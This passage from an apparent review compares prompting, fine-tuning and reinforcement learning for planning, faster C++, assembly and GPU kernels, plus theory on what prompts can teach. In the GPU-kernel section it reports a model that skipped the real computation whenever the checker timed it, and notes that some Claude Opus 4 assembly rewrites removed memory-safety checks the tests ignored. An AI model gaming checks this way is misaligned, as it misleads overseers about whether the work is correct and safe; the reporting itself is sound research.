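They then tried to reach similar quality without optimal training data. For each of the four domains, they trained a new model on 100,000 plans from LAMA, a configuration of Fast Downward that they stopped after its first plan. The model then went through 15 rounds of self-improvement. In each round, it generated 200 plans for each of 2,000 problems. A program discarded the invalid plans, merged the rest into a graph of states linked by actions, and searched the graph for the shortest path to the goal. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the shortest plan found so far for each problem.

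Merging can produce a plan that is shorter than any the model wrote. Suppose one plan reaches a state in 3 actions and needs 9 more to finish, while another reaches the same state in 7 actions and needs 4 more. The plans have 12 and 11 actions, but joining the start of the first to the end of the second gives a plan with 7.

With 1,000 attempts per test problem, the final models' plans were on average 30.3% shorter than LAMA's first plans. Those first plans are a weak baseline because LAMA had not yet searched for shorter ones. When it kept searching for up to 20 minutes, its plans were only about 10% to 16% longer than the models' best on problems both solved.

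The next table counts optimal plans on the problems that every method solved, including the optimal planner.

| Method | Blocksworld (of 625) | Logistics (of 169) | Labyrinth (of 955) | Sokoban (of 468) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA, first plan | 62 | 47 | 246 | 118 | 21.3 |
| Model before self-improvement, 10 attempts | 76 | 62 | 284 | 195 | 27.8 |
| Same model, 1,000 attempts and graph search | 116 | 63 | 389 | 258 | 37.3 |
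| Model after self-improvement, 10 attempts | 495 | 95 | 619 | 406 | 72.8 |
| Same model, 1,000 attempts | 600 | 95 | 657 | 439 | 80.8 |
| LAMA, up to 20 minutes | 595 | 106 | 635 | 421 | 79.3 |

The first model mostly reproduced the quality of its training data, even with a hundred times as many attempts. After self-improvement, ten attempts were enough to find far more optimal plans. The retraining depended on search to find better plans, and the models wrote six million candidates per domain over 15 rounds. In effect, Gieselmann and colleagues ran a large search in advance and stored the results in the weights.

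LAMA found nearly as many optimal plans in 20 minutes as the final model did with 1,000 attempts. With ten attempts, the model was much faster, averaging 0.5 to 4 seconds per problem. It may have a larger advantage on harder problems, where the minimum plan length is unknown. In Logistics, the shortest plans for the problems in the table have about 27 actions, while the model's plans for the full test set averaged 145.

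The Logistics results also show a limit of the method. The final model found 95 optimal plans whether it had 10 attempts or 1,000. Graph search can only recombine actions that appear in the model's plans, so an action missing from those plans can't enter the training data. Gieselmann and colleagues acknowledge this and propose adding a search that explores beyond the model's suggestions.

None of this tests a prompted or even a pretrained model. The test problems also came from the same generators as the training problems, so the experiment doesn't address the failures on new domains and longer plans.

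### Evolving a planner through prompts

*GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026) seeks short plans through prompting alone. As in Silver and colleagues' work on generalised planning, the model writes a Python function to solve every problem in a domain. To improve the function, GenePlan maintains a population of ten programs and shows GPT-4o several of them, along with their errors or average plan lengths. GPT-4o combines and modifies them into a new program, which GenePlan runs on five to ten training problems. VAL checks the plans, and a failed problem counts as a very long plan. Each generation adds ten new programs, after which GenePlan keeps the best ten overall. It stops after ten generations.

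Murray and colleagues used eight domains, two of which they invented so that GPT-4o could not have been trained on them. On 30 test problems per domain, GenePlan's average score was 0.91, compared with 0.93 for LAMA with 30 minutes per problem and 0.64 for GPT-4o with Silver and colleagues' original method. Fast Downward's optimal setting scored only 0.42 because it ran out of time on more than half the problems, though every plan it found was as short as possible.

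GenePlan and LAMA nearly tied overall, but their scores differed widely in some domains. In Research, one of the new domains, GenePlan scored 0.71 and LAMA 1.00. In Trapnewspapers, a delivery domain, GenePlan scored 0.94 and LAMA 0.70, partly because LAMA left 13% of the problems unsolved. Optimal planning failed on every problem in three domains, so a score of 1 there only means that no other tested method did better.

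Another version of GenePlan gave every program the same score. It cost about as much to run but averaged only about 0.56, no better than the original method. Extra model calls alone were therefore not enough, and much of GenePlan's gain came from scoring programs by the measured length of their plans. GenePlan was not compared with requesting 100 independent programs and keeping the one that did best on the training problems, so we can't tell how much evolution added beyond selection.

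Evolving a planner with GenePlan cost $1.82 per domain on average and took about 11 minutes, and the finished program needed half a second per problem. GenePlan saved time over LAMA after 2 to 355 problems, depending on the domain. But when actions, predicates and objects had generic names, it solved no problems in any domain. It also failed on every Sokoban problem, where GPT-4o tried to write a search algorithm. Gieselmann and colleagues' trained models solved over 94% of their Sokoban problems, so training has an advantage in at least one domain that lacks a simple strategy. However, GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one might write a better search.

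### Measuring speed

The usual measure for programs is speedup, the old running time divided by the new one. Two of the main studies give a wrong or slower program a speedup of 1, because the user can keep the original. If half of a model's programs are correct and run three times as fast, and the rest are wrong, the average speedup is 2. The average therefore has to be reported with the share of correct programs.

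Timing is also noisy. In *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits*, Shypula, Madaan and colleagues (2023) timed 500 pairs of identical programs with a standard benchmarking tool. The average measured speedup was 1.12, and in the top 5% of pairs it was 1.91. They therefore ran their programs on a simulated processor, which gives the same time on every run.

A large speedup doesn't show that a program is close to optimal, since the original may have been slow. *KernelShift* (2026) compares running time with a limit set by the hardware:

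```
minimum time = max( operations / peak operations per second,
                    bytes moved / bytes per second )
```

If a task needs 2 milliseconds for its arithmetic and 3 milliseconds to move its data, no program can finish in under 3 milliseconds. A program that takes 15 milliseconds reaches 20% of this speed limit. On two collections of low-level routines for Arm processors, code by human experts reached 7% to 8% of the limit, and the best agents reached two to three times that. On a third collection, the experts reached 43% and beat every agent. Real programs may be unable to reach the limit, so these figures don't measure how much improvement is still possible. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), from NVIDIA, uses a similar limit for GPU programs and scores how much of the gap between a baseline and the limit a program closes.

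### Faster C++

Shypula and colleagues collected 77,967 pairs of slower and faster C++ programs that the same person had submitted to a programming competition. They tested models on 978 programs from 41 other problems. This is their comparison for GPT-3.5, with a single attempt and with the fastest correct program out of eight:

| Method, all with GPT-3.5 | One attempt: correct (%) / speedup | Best of eight: correct (%) / speedup |
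|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 80.67 / 1.20× | 98.77 / 1.54× |
| Four retrieved examples | 79.65 / 1.55× | 95.71 / 2.19× |
| Fine-tuning on 4,085 selected pairs | 59.10 / 2.70× | 95.40 / 6.74× |
| Fine-tuning on selected and synthetic pairs | 61.55 / 3.02× | 95.09 / 6.86× |

Every row uses the same model and number of attempts, so the comparison is good evidence for fine-tuning. Sampling eight times helped the prompted model much less than it helped the fine-tuned one. GPT-4 with retrieved examples reached 3.93×, slightly above the 3.66× of the human programmers in the test set but well below the fine-tuned GPT-3.5.

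Fine-tuning also made single attempts less reliable, with correctness falling from about 81% to 59%. The model had probably learned to make bigger changes, such as replacing an algorithm, which bring large gains when they work. Picking the best of eight attempts removes most failures, but it requires tests good enough to catch them. Shypula and colleagues had about 100 tests per problem, and they used the same tests to pick the best program and to score it.

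The quality of the training data mattered more than the quantity. Shypula and colleagues selected 4,085 pairs with the largest speedups, allowing at most four per problem. With best-of-eight sampling, the open model CodeLlama 13B reached a 3.43× speedup after fine-tuning on these pairs, compared with 2.71× after fine-tuning on the full set. The smaller set also gave more correct programs, 85% compared with 75%.

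They also made use of the mediocre examples by labelling every faster program from 1 to 10 according to how close it came to the best solutions for its problem. They trained on all the pairs with these labels, then asked for a program rated 10. This raised CodeLlama's best-of-eight speedup to 5.65×, although correctness fell to 71%. The labels let the model distinguish small improvements from large ones, which it cannot do with ordinary fine-tuning.

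C++ is a familiar language, so these results concern a skill that is rare in the training data more than a missing language.

### Faster assembly

In *SuperCoder*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on 7,872 programs to train Qwen2.5-Coder 7B to speed up assembly, the low-level code that a compiler produces. The model received a C program and the assembly that the compiler GCC had produced from it at its highest standard optimisation level, and had to write a faster version. The reward was the speedup if the new assembly passed every test, and zero if it failed any.

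| Model, one attempt | Correct (%) | Average speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, untrained | 61.4 | 1.10× |
| Claude Opus 4, untrained on the task | 51.5 | 1.43× |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, fine-tuned on its own best of eight | 92.5 | 1.39× |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, reinforcement learning | 95.0 | 1.46× |

A model can get every answer right by copying the compiler's output, so correctness alone means little here. At least three quarters of the untrained Qwen model's answers had a speedup of 1.00.

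The trained Qwen has a higher average speedup than Opus 4 because it breaks fewer programs. Opus often found better improvements but broke the program almost half the time. Since wrong programs count as a speedup of 1×, Opus's correct programs must have averaged about 1.8×, compared with 1.5× for Qwen's. Some of Opus's gains are also questionable, because roughly a quarter of its successful rewrites removed a check that guards against memory corruption, which the tests don't penalise.

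Wei and colleagues gave the untrained model a search budget. With eight attempts, its best programs were nearly as fast on average as the trained model's single attempts. Reinforcement learning therefore let the model write, in one attempt, programs roughly as fast as those it could already find by searching with a checker. Fine-tuning on the results of that search gave almost the same improvement as reinforcement learning, and the two methods' uncertainty ranges overlap. But the trained model also improved with search, reaching a 1.93× speedup with eight attempts. Opus 4 reached 1.59× with four attempts and 1.68× after six rounds of feedback.

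Prompting did not replace this training. Adding two solved examples to the prompt lowered Opus's correctness from 51.5% to 15%. Agrawal and colleagues' prompt optimizer, GEPA, raised GPT-4o's correctness from 5% to 7.5% and left its speedup essentially unchanged. The trained model still needs a correct program to start from. When Wei and colleagues gave it only the C code, none of its output compiled.

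### Faster GPU kernels

*CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of training against prompting with tools. The researchers trained Seed1.6, a ByteDance model with 230 billion weights, to write kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for programming GPUs. They estimate that CUDA makes up less than 0.01% of pretraining data, citing papers on public code collections, so it is rare but not absent. They used reinforcement learning on 6,000 problems and let the model compile, test and time its kernels.

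Every model had the same tools and instructions and up to 200 turns per problem. The 250 problems came from KernelBench, where the task is to write faster versions of operations written in PyTorch, a Python library for machine learning. The speedup is relative to torch.compile, PyTorch's automatic optimizer, and is a geometric mean over correct kernels only.

| Model | Correct (%) | Correct and faster than torch.compile (%) | Speedup |
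|---|---|---|---|
| Seed1.6, before training | 74.0 | 27.2 | 0.69× |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.2 | 69.6 | 1.42× |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.2 | 66.4 | 1.46× |
| Seed1.6, after training | 98.8 | 96.8 | 2.11× |

Before training, Seed1.6 had the same checker and turn limit, so the checker alone can't explain the improvement. Training without the checker's feedback wasn't enough either, since a version trained to write each kernel in a single turn beat torch.compile on only 14.1% of the problems. The comparison with the two prompted models somewhat favours the trained model, because it had practised with these exact tools on similar problems. The prompted models also date from late 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

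The choice of reward affected speed much more than correctness. Dai and colleagues rewarded kernels for being at least 5% faster than each of two baselines. When they rewarded the raw speedup instead, 96.8% of the kernels were still correct, but the share that beat torch.compile fell to 60.4%. They suggest that a few easy problems with huge speedups dominate a raw reward.

Rewarding speed also encourages cheating. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that wrote a kernel, never ran it, and skipped the real computation in the setting where the checker measured time. Other kernels were legitimate but sped up only one minor step and left the slow part unchanged. Kernels from one earlier trained model were faster than the PyTorch baseline on 30.6% of a set of problems, but at least 20% faster on only 9.2%. A test that counts any speedup as a success would not distinguish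 these larger gains from marginal ones.

Picking the best kernel from several rounds can improve results as much as training does. The trained model in *daVinci-kernel* (2026) reached a speedup of at least 1.2× on 31.0% of the medium-difficulty KernelBench problems with its last attempt, and on 63.2% with its best one. In *AlphaLab* (2026), prompted models ran up to 50 experiments per campaign. On the 54 problems that both models solved, GPT-5.2 averaged a 5.17× speedup over torch.compile and Claude Opus averaged 4.63×. Both figures are much higher than the trained Seed1.6's 2.11×, but the hardware and problems differ, and the papers may have used different kinds of average. For speedups of 1, 1 and 8, the arithmetic mean is 3.3 and the geometric mean is 2.

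### Training on the problem itself

A model can also keep training while it works on a single problem. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) tested this on TriMul, a matrix operation from a public competition. The fastest human-written kernel took 1,371 microseconds. The best of 25,600 kernels sampled without training took 5,352, and plain reinforcement learning with the same number of samples produced one that took 5,329. The full method reached 1,203 by combining a training objective that favours exceptional results with a search that builds on earlier kernels.

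Search without further training can do better on other problems. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) started with a model already trained on 80 KernelBench tasks and compared ways of using the same amount of compute. Randomly sampling more kernels worked better than one to five further training steps on a problem. The TriMul experiment used about 50 steps, so five may be too few.

Later systems have produced faster TriMul kernels than the trained model did. The best kernel in *EurekAgent* (2026), which came from a system of agents, was about 10.8% faster than the trained model's on the same GPU. The test controlled for hardware and timing, but not for the model or the amount of search. A lead of that size can also depend on the software version. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) compared the trained model's kernel with one from K-Search, another automated system, under three versions of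 Triton, the language both kernels use. K-Search's kernel was about 10% faster in the oldest version and 1% faster in the newest.

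## Theory and controlled training: what each route can teach

Most of the models that researchers trained to write faster programs already had some ability to do so. It is harder to establish whether prompting or training can teach a model something it can't do at all, because outsiders rarely know what a large model's pretraining data contained. Some researchers therefore prove mathematically what a prompt can make a network do while its weights stay fixed. Others train small models on data they control, or invent tasks that can't have been in any model's training data.

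### Examples as evidence about the task

According to Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, a model uses the solved examples in a prompt to infer what they have in common, drawing on what it learned in pretraining. Let D be the examples, x a new input, y an answer and t a task the model has learned. Its prediction is then an average over tasks:

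```
p(y | x, D) = sum over tasks t of:  p(y | x, t) p(t | D)
```

The first factor depends on how well the model does task t, and the second, p(t | D), depends on how strongly the examples D point to t. By Bayes' rule, p(t | D) is proportional to p(D | t) p(t), where the prior p(t) reflects how common the task was in pretraining.

Suppose a model has learned two things to do with a list of three numbers. It can sort them in ascending order, with a prior of 90%, or reverse them, with a prior of 10%. Whichever task it follows, it writes the right answer with probability 0.9 and each of the other five orderings with probability 0.02. Three examples change the probabilities of the two tasks like this:

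| Latest example | Sorting (%) | Reversing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 90 | 10 |
| 3 2 1 → 1 2 3 | 90 | 10 |
| 2 3 1 → 1 3 2 | 16.7 | 83.3 |
| 1 2 3 → 3 2 1 | 0.4 | 99.6 |

The first example fits both tasks, so it leaves their probabilities unchanged. The second fits only reversing, which gives 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 for sorting and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for reversing. After rescaling, reversing has a probability of 83.3%, so the model switches tasks without any change to its parameters.

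Now suppose the examples show a task the model has not learned, moving the first number to the end, as in 1 2 3 → 2 3 1. If this task has a prior of zero, its probability stays at zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the evidence. Examples that fit neither known task are equally unlikely under both, so even after a hundred of them the odds would still be nine to one and the model would still mostly sort.

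A prior of one in a million gives a very different result. Each such example favours the new task by a factor of 0.9/0.02 = 45, so its probability reaches about 80% after four examples and 99.5% after five. On this account, it matters much more whether a task is rare or absent than whether it is rare or common. Real examples are seldom this informative, but the distinction helps explain why knowing what was in the training data is so important and so difficult.

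Even when the examples identify the task, the model may do it badly. Three examples made almost no difference in EsoLang-Bench, perhaps because the models already knew which language to write but could not program in it. In the formula, p(t | D) would be close to 1 and p(y | x, t) would be poor.

In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) tested the limits of this account on coin flips. They pretrained small networks on sequences from coins of every possible bias, then tried to adapt them with a soft prompt, a series of learned vectors used in place of words. With a soft prompt, the networks predicted a coin with a bias of 0.2 as well as possible. But when each sequence came from one of two coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, no prompt reached the best possible predictions, while full fine-tuning did, as did LoRA on the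 transformer.

The network had already learned both coins, so the prompts failed on a mixture of known tasks, not on a task with zero prior probability. The prompt works like a record of earlier flips, and as the record gets longer, the network assigns more probability to one bias. No such record could make it rule out a fair coin while keeping both 0.2 and 0.8 likely. This clearly shows that changing the weights can do something a prompt can't, but predicting coin flips has little in common with writing a program.

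The account also doesn't define what counts as one task. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say what is substantially new to a frontier model. A model that has learned to follow written rules can move the first number to the end from a description alone, even if it has never seen an example. The planning models that Corrêa and colleagues tested probably relied on a similar ability when they applied the rules in a domain file. A new task can also combine familiar ones. The idea of a zero prior therefore helps explain a failure afterwards, but users can't predict from it which tasks will fail.

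### What a prefix can change

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, looked for limits on both methods in the network itself. For each position, an attention layer gives the tokens available to it weights that add up to 1, then outputs the weighted average of those tokens' value vectors. Prefix-tuning puts learned vectors before the input in every layer. It can do anything a text prompt in the same place can do, so any limit on what a prefix can do also applies to a prompt.

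A prefix of one vector adds one more item to the competition for attention and leaves the scores of the other tokens unchanged. If it receives a share a of the attention, then

```
new weight on a token = (1 - a) × old weight
new output            = (1 - a) × old output + a × value vector of the prefix
```

For example, three tokens might have attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A prefix that takes 0.4 of the attention reduces them to 0.30, 0.18 and 0.12, so the ratio is still 5:3:2. The prefix can shift the layer's output in a fixed direction, but it can't give the second token more weight than the first. Fine-tuning can reverse their order because it changes the matrices that produce the attention scores.

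Petrov and colleagues tested this by training small transformers to process lists of digits and then trying to teach each one a further task.

| New task | Tasks in pretraining | With a learned prefix (%) | With changed weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort descending | Sort ascending | 0 | 85 |
| Sort descending | Sort ascending, sort descending, add 1, add 2 | 90 | High, no figure given |
| Sort ascending, then add 1 | The same four | 93 | Not reported |
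| Replace each digit by how often it occurs | The same four | 1 | 92 |

In the second row, the model had learned all four tasks but could not tell which one the user wanted until the prefix specified it. The third row is a new combination of two known skills. Counting the digits needs a skill that none of the pretraining tasks taught, and the prefix failed. A version of LoRA succeeded with exactly as many trainable parameters, so the prefix did not fail simply because it was too small.

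Fine-tuning can, however, make a model lose abilities it already had. The model that learned to sort in descending order scored 0% on ascending order afterwards. Removing a prefix, by contrast, restores the original model.

The fixed ratio applies only within a single layer. A prefix changes the first layer's output, which is the second layer's input, so it can change what the second layer attends to. Petrov and colleagues show that this indirect effect is still more restricted than fine-tuning. But in experiments with large language models, *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that prefixes changed the attention pattern considerably and still performed badly. Fixed attention explains the sorting failure well, but it may not be the main reason prefixes fail in larger models.

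Petrov and colleagues expect that a prompt can't teach a model to translate into a language it has never seen, even with many example translations. That is a large extrapolation from sorting digits. The closest evidence is ambiguous, because the examples that helped o3-mini in MoonBit may have worked by drawing on its knowledge of Rust.

### Transformers that a prompt can program

Other theorists have proved results that seem to contradict these. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) shows that there is a transformer powerful enough to approximate any Lipschitz function when given the right soft prompt. Lipschitz functions, whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input, are a very broad class. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) describes a later construction that needs only one attention head,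 although the number of layers grows with the length of the input.

A construction by Petrov and colleagues illustrates how this is possible. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, and the model must respond to each input token with one output token. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to assign the outputs. An ordinary prompt token has only three possible values, so it can select among at most three of these assignments. One learned vector can store all three outputs as numbers, so it can specify any of the 27. A transformer built for the purpose then looks up the output for the input token it receives.

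These results concern what a purpose-built transformer can do, while the attention result concerns one whose weights pretraining has already fixed. The purpose-built transformer never has to change how it distributes attention over the input, because looking up an entry works the same way for every table. Whoever writes the table must also know the answers already, and a user with a new task does not know them.

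Hsu and Lai (2026) prove in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that soft prompts can make even a one-layer transformer with random weights approximate any function in a class of fairly smooth functions. Each vector in the prompt stores an input and the function's output for it. Attention gives more weight to stored inputs near the new one, so the model's answer is a weighted average of their outputs.

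This doesn't overturn the attention result either. In Hsu and Lai's setting, the input is a single token, so there is no relative attention within the input to change, whereas sorting requires the model to compare several tokens. The method also fills in gaps between known answers, and it needs many of them when the input has many dimensions. For the smoothest functions they consider, halving the error bound takes about 2.8 times as many samples in one dimension and 64 times as many in ten, ignoring logarithmic factors.

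Users normally write prompts in words, which have less capacity than learned vectors. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove that a text prompt much shorter than the answer barely affects the average prediction error over that answer. A prompt that is much too long outweighs the question, so the model gives the same answer to different questions of equal length that end in the same token. They recommend keeping the prompt's length in proportion to the answer's.

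That advice goes further than the proofs support. The problems appear only beyond some length, which depends on the model and could be very large. In Akhauri and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 kept improving as its prompts grew to about 270,000 tokens, although each answer was a single number. Yu and colleagues also prove something more useful in practice, which is that finding the best text prompt for a task is NP-hard. A good prompt may therefore exist even when an automatic optimizer such as GEPA fails to find one.

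### Written steps and tools

All these limits are less restrictive when the model can write down its reasoning. A transformer applies the same number of layers to each token, which limits how much it can compute before writing the next one. But its earlier output becomes part of its input, so it can build on intermediate results as long as they fit in the context. A model that can sort in ascending order and reverse a list can sort in descending order by writing out the ascending list first. Yu and colleagues cite a proof that prompts can make a suitably built transformer carry out any computation a computer can.

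Tools extend the range further. The digit-counting task that no prefix could teach takes one line of Python:

```
[digits.count(d) for d in digits]
```

A model that knows Python and can run it can count with code, so it doesn't need the right attention pattern for counting. The agents that generated Brainfuck from Python benefited in the same way. But the model still has to choose the right steps or write the right program. Tools help most when a task is hard to carry out but easy to describe in a language the model knows.

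### The same information in the prompt and in the weights

Fine-tuning can produce behaviour that a prompt can't, but it may generalise less well from the same information. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares giving Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts in the prompt with fine-tuning it on the same facts.

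One dataset describes fictional celebrities. For some of them, every training sentence puts the name before the description, for example by saying that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film. The test gives the description and asks for the name. With the whole dataset in the prompt, the model answered nearly every question correctly. After fine-tuning, it got almost none right, and always preferred names that had come after descriptions in the training data.

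The training objective explains this. Fine-tuning on "A is B" makes B more likely after A, but nothing in the objective makes A more likely after B. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can use both halves to answer. CodeT5's trouble with renamed blocks probably has a similar cause.

The prompt had a smaller, moderate advantage in tests on an invented hierarchy of 110 categories, and almost none for categories about which the model had only one fact. On some questions, a smaller Gemini model did better with fine-tuning than with the prompt. Fine-tuning also improved a great deal, and beat the prompt in many tests, when Lampinen and colleagues first had a model write out what followed from the facts, including the reversed statements, and added those inferences to the training data. Poor generalisation after fine-tuning is therefore partly a problem with the training data, which developers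 can fix.

Fine-tuning can also teach a general way of using knowledge the model already has. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026), a small model knew facts about many subjects but could not tell from examples in a prompt which kind of fact the user wanted. After fine-tuning on some of the subjects, it could infer this for the others too.

Learning facts is quite different from learning to write in a new language. Lampinen and colleagues' closest test to an unfamiliar procedure uses "derivatoids", an invented operation on mathematical expressions that looks like taking a derivative. It turns 5ˣ into x⁵ and sin(x) into meep(x), and it has rules for combining expressions:

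```
sin(x) × 5^x   becomes   5^x × sin(x) + meep(x) × x^5
```

The test used combinations missing from the examples, although each part had appeared separately. Prompting worked better than fine-tuning when there were few examples, but adding more steadily improved fine-tuning and hardly changed the prompted results. This agrees with experience in Gleam and MoonBit, where a model learned more from thousands of functions than from a few examples.

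The derivatoid results are preliminary, and the score measures text overlap with the right answer instead of correctness. Applying a rewriting rule requires no search, so the test is closer to learning a new language's grammar than to planning.

*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) offers a theory of when prompting or fine-tuning should work better. Prompting is limited by how many examples fit in the context, and fine-tuning by how much information the change in the weights can store. If every example fits in the prompt and fine-tuning still does better, the gap is at least partly because the model failed to use information in the prompt. That part of fine-tuning's advantage should shrink as models get better at using long prompts. The theory assumes that the examples are independent samples of one task, which is roughly true of generated planning problems but not of a manual.

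### Reinforcement learning from almost no successes

Reinforcement learning with a checker needs no example answers, so it could in principle teach a model something that nobody has shown it. Researchers disagree about whether it does.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. They compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models did better when both had many attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter model given 128 attempts per problem solved about 9% more problems before reinforcement learning than after it.

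A made-up case with two problems shows how this can happen. Before training, a model solves the first problem in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% and never solves the second. Averaged over the two problems, its chance of success in one attempt rises from 6% to 45%, but its chance of at least one success in 128 attempts falls from about 96% to 50%.

The usual training method also can't learn from a problem the model never solves. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain this for GRPO, which samples a group of attempts at each problem and compares their rewards:

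```
advantage of an attempt = (its reward - average reward) / standard deviation
```

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, its advantage is about 3.9 and each failure's is about -0.26, so training makes the successful answer much more likely. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the rewards.

Yue and colleagues used public problems in familiar notation, many of which the original models could solve. Their results are good evidence about such problems but weaker evidence about a new language. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called DELTA to test this harder case. Its main task, Manufactoria, comes from a 2010 browser game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues invented a programming language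 for these factories and wrote new puzzles, so neither can have been in a model's pretraining data. A program can remove a colour from the front of the tape, add one to the end, and choose where the robot goes next.

They trained Qwen3-4B on 742 puzzles that ask for a factory that accepts only tapes with a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The prompt explained the whole language and included an example program. Without training, the model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. The results of training depended on the reward:

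| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 for passing every test, otherwise 0 | No progress |
| Share of tests passed | Early progress, but almost no complete solutions |
| Share of tests first, then 1 or 0 | Under 1% solved for about 450 steps, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

Partial credit alone probably stalls because a bad program can pass many tests. For example, a factory that rejects every robot passes every test where rejection is correct. But partial credit moved the model close enough to a solution that it occasionally found one, which the all-or-nothing reward could then reinforce.

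This is perhaps the best evidence that training can succeed where prompting with full documentation fails, because the model and the language are the same in both cases. It doesn't prove that the model started with no ability. Zero successes in 12,800 attempts, 128 at each of 100 test puzzles, is compatible with a success rate of up to about one in 4,300. Training uses 768 attempts per step, so it can find solutions too rare to show up in the test. As with priors in the task-selection account, the difference between a tiny chance and zero matters a great deal, and an experiment of this size can't detect it.

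The method also failed on a harder kind of puzzle in the same language, where the model never produced a complete solution. Practising on related puzzles first could replace partial credit if those puzzles involved matching patterns, but not if they treated the colours as binary digits, even though the difficulty was similar.

Like a private language, Manufactoria has a new notation and a checker. But it is much smaller than a real language, with no libraries or types to learn, and the test puzzles were of the same kind as the training puzzles. Sun and colleagues studied transfer separately, using programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training on six basic kinds of simulation, the model solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two of them in new ways. It solved almost no problems with unusual motion, such as a ball that repeats the same path forever. They interpret this as a failure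 to discover new kinds of solution. The model may instead have learned programs that are accurate only for typical motion, since a correct simulator should work from any starting position.

### Follow-ups in 2026

The results of Yue and colleagues and of Sun and colleagues are easier to reconcile for tasks with many steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training improves single steps, which can make whole chains of steps possible for the first time. A model that gets each step right half the time completes a 20-step solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it completes the solution about 12% of the time. A user would reasonably say that the model had learned to do the task, even though it had learned no new step.

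Later results are mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training a 14-billion-weight Qwen model raised its score with one attempt by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its score with 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-weight model through training on school mathematics. Its score rose from 58.0% to 61.3% with one attempt and from 94.5% to 96.9% with 256. They conclude that the knowledge was already in the model, which is fair for most of these problems, but the rise with 256 attempts is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. Neither result is much evidence about unfamiliar tasks, since the models could already solve most of the problems.

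A closer look at the solutions is also inconclusive. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares 16 programs from before training with 16 from after it. For one problem, the model used three methods before training and only one of them afterwards. For another, 11 of the 16 later programs used a binary search that none of the earlier ones had. But a method that the original model used 10% of the time would be missing from 16 samples almost one time in five, so the search may not have been new to the model.

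Cai and colleagues had more success by first training the model on a few solutions. In each of three rounds, they found problems a model could solve only after many attempts or not at all, and fine-tuned it on a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of them. They then continued with ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five models, the share of mathematics problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the original models. Reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points.

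The new ideas probably came from the teacher, which is consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding that learning from a stronger model's solutions does extend what a model can solve. Belcamino and colleagues' planning model needed a similar start. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports that models fail to learn some problems even when a few of their attempts earn a reward.

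A company with a private language may have no stronger model to use as the teacher. Its programmers could write twenty worked solutions by hand, but Cai and colleagues' models could already use mathematical notation, and nobody has shown that so few solutions would be enough for a language missing from the model's training data.
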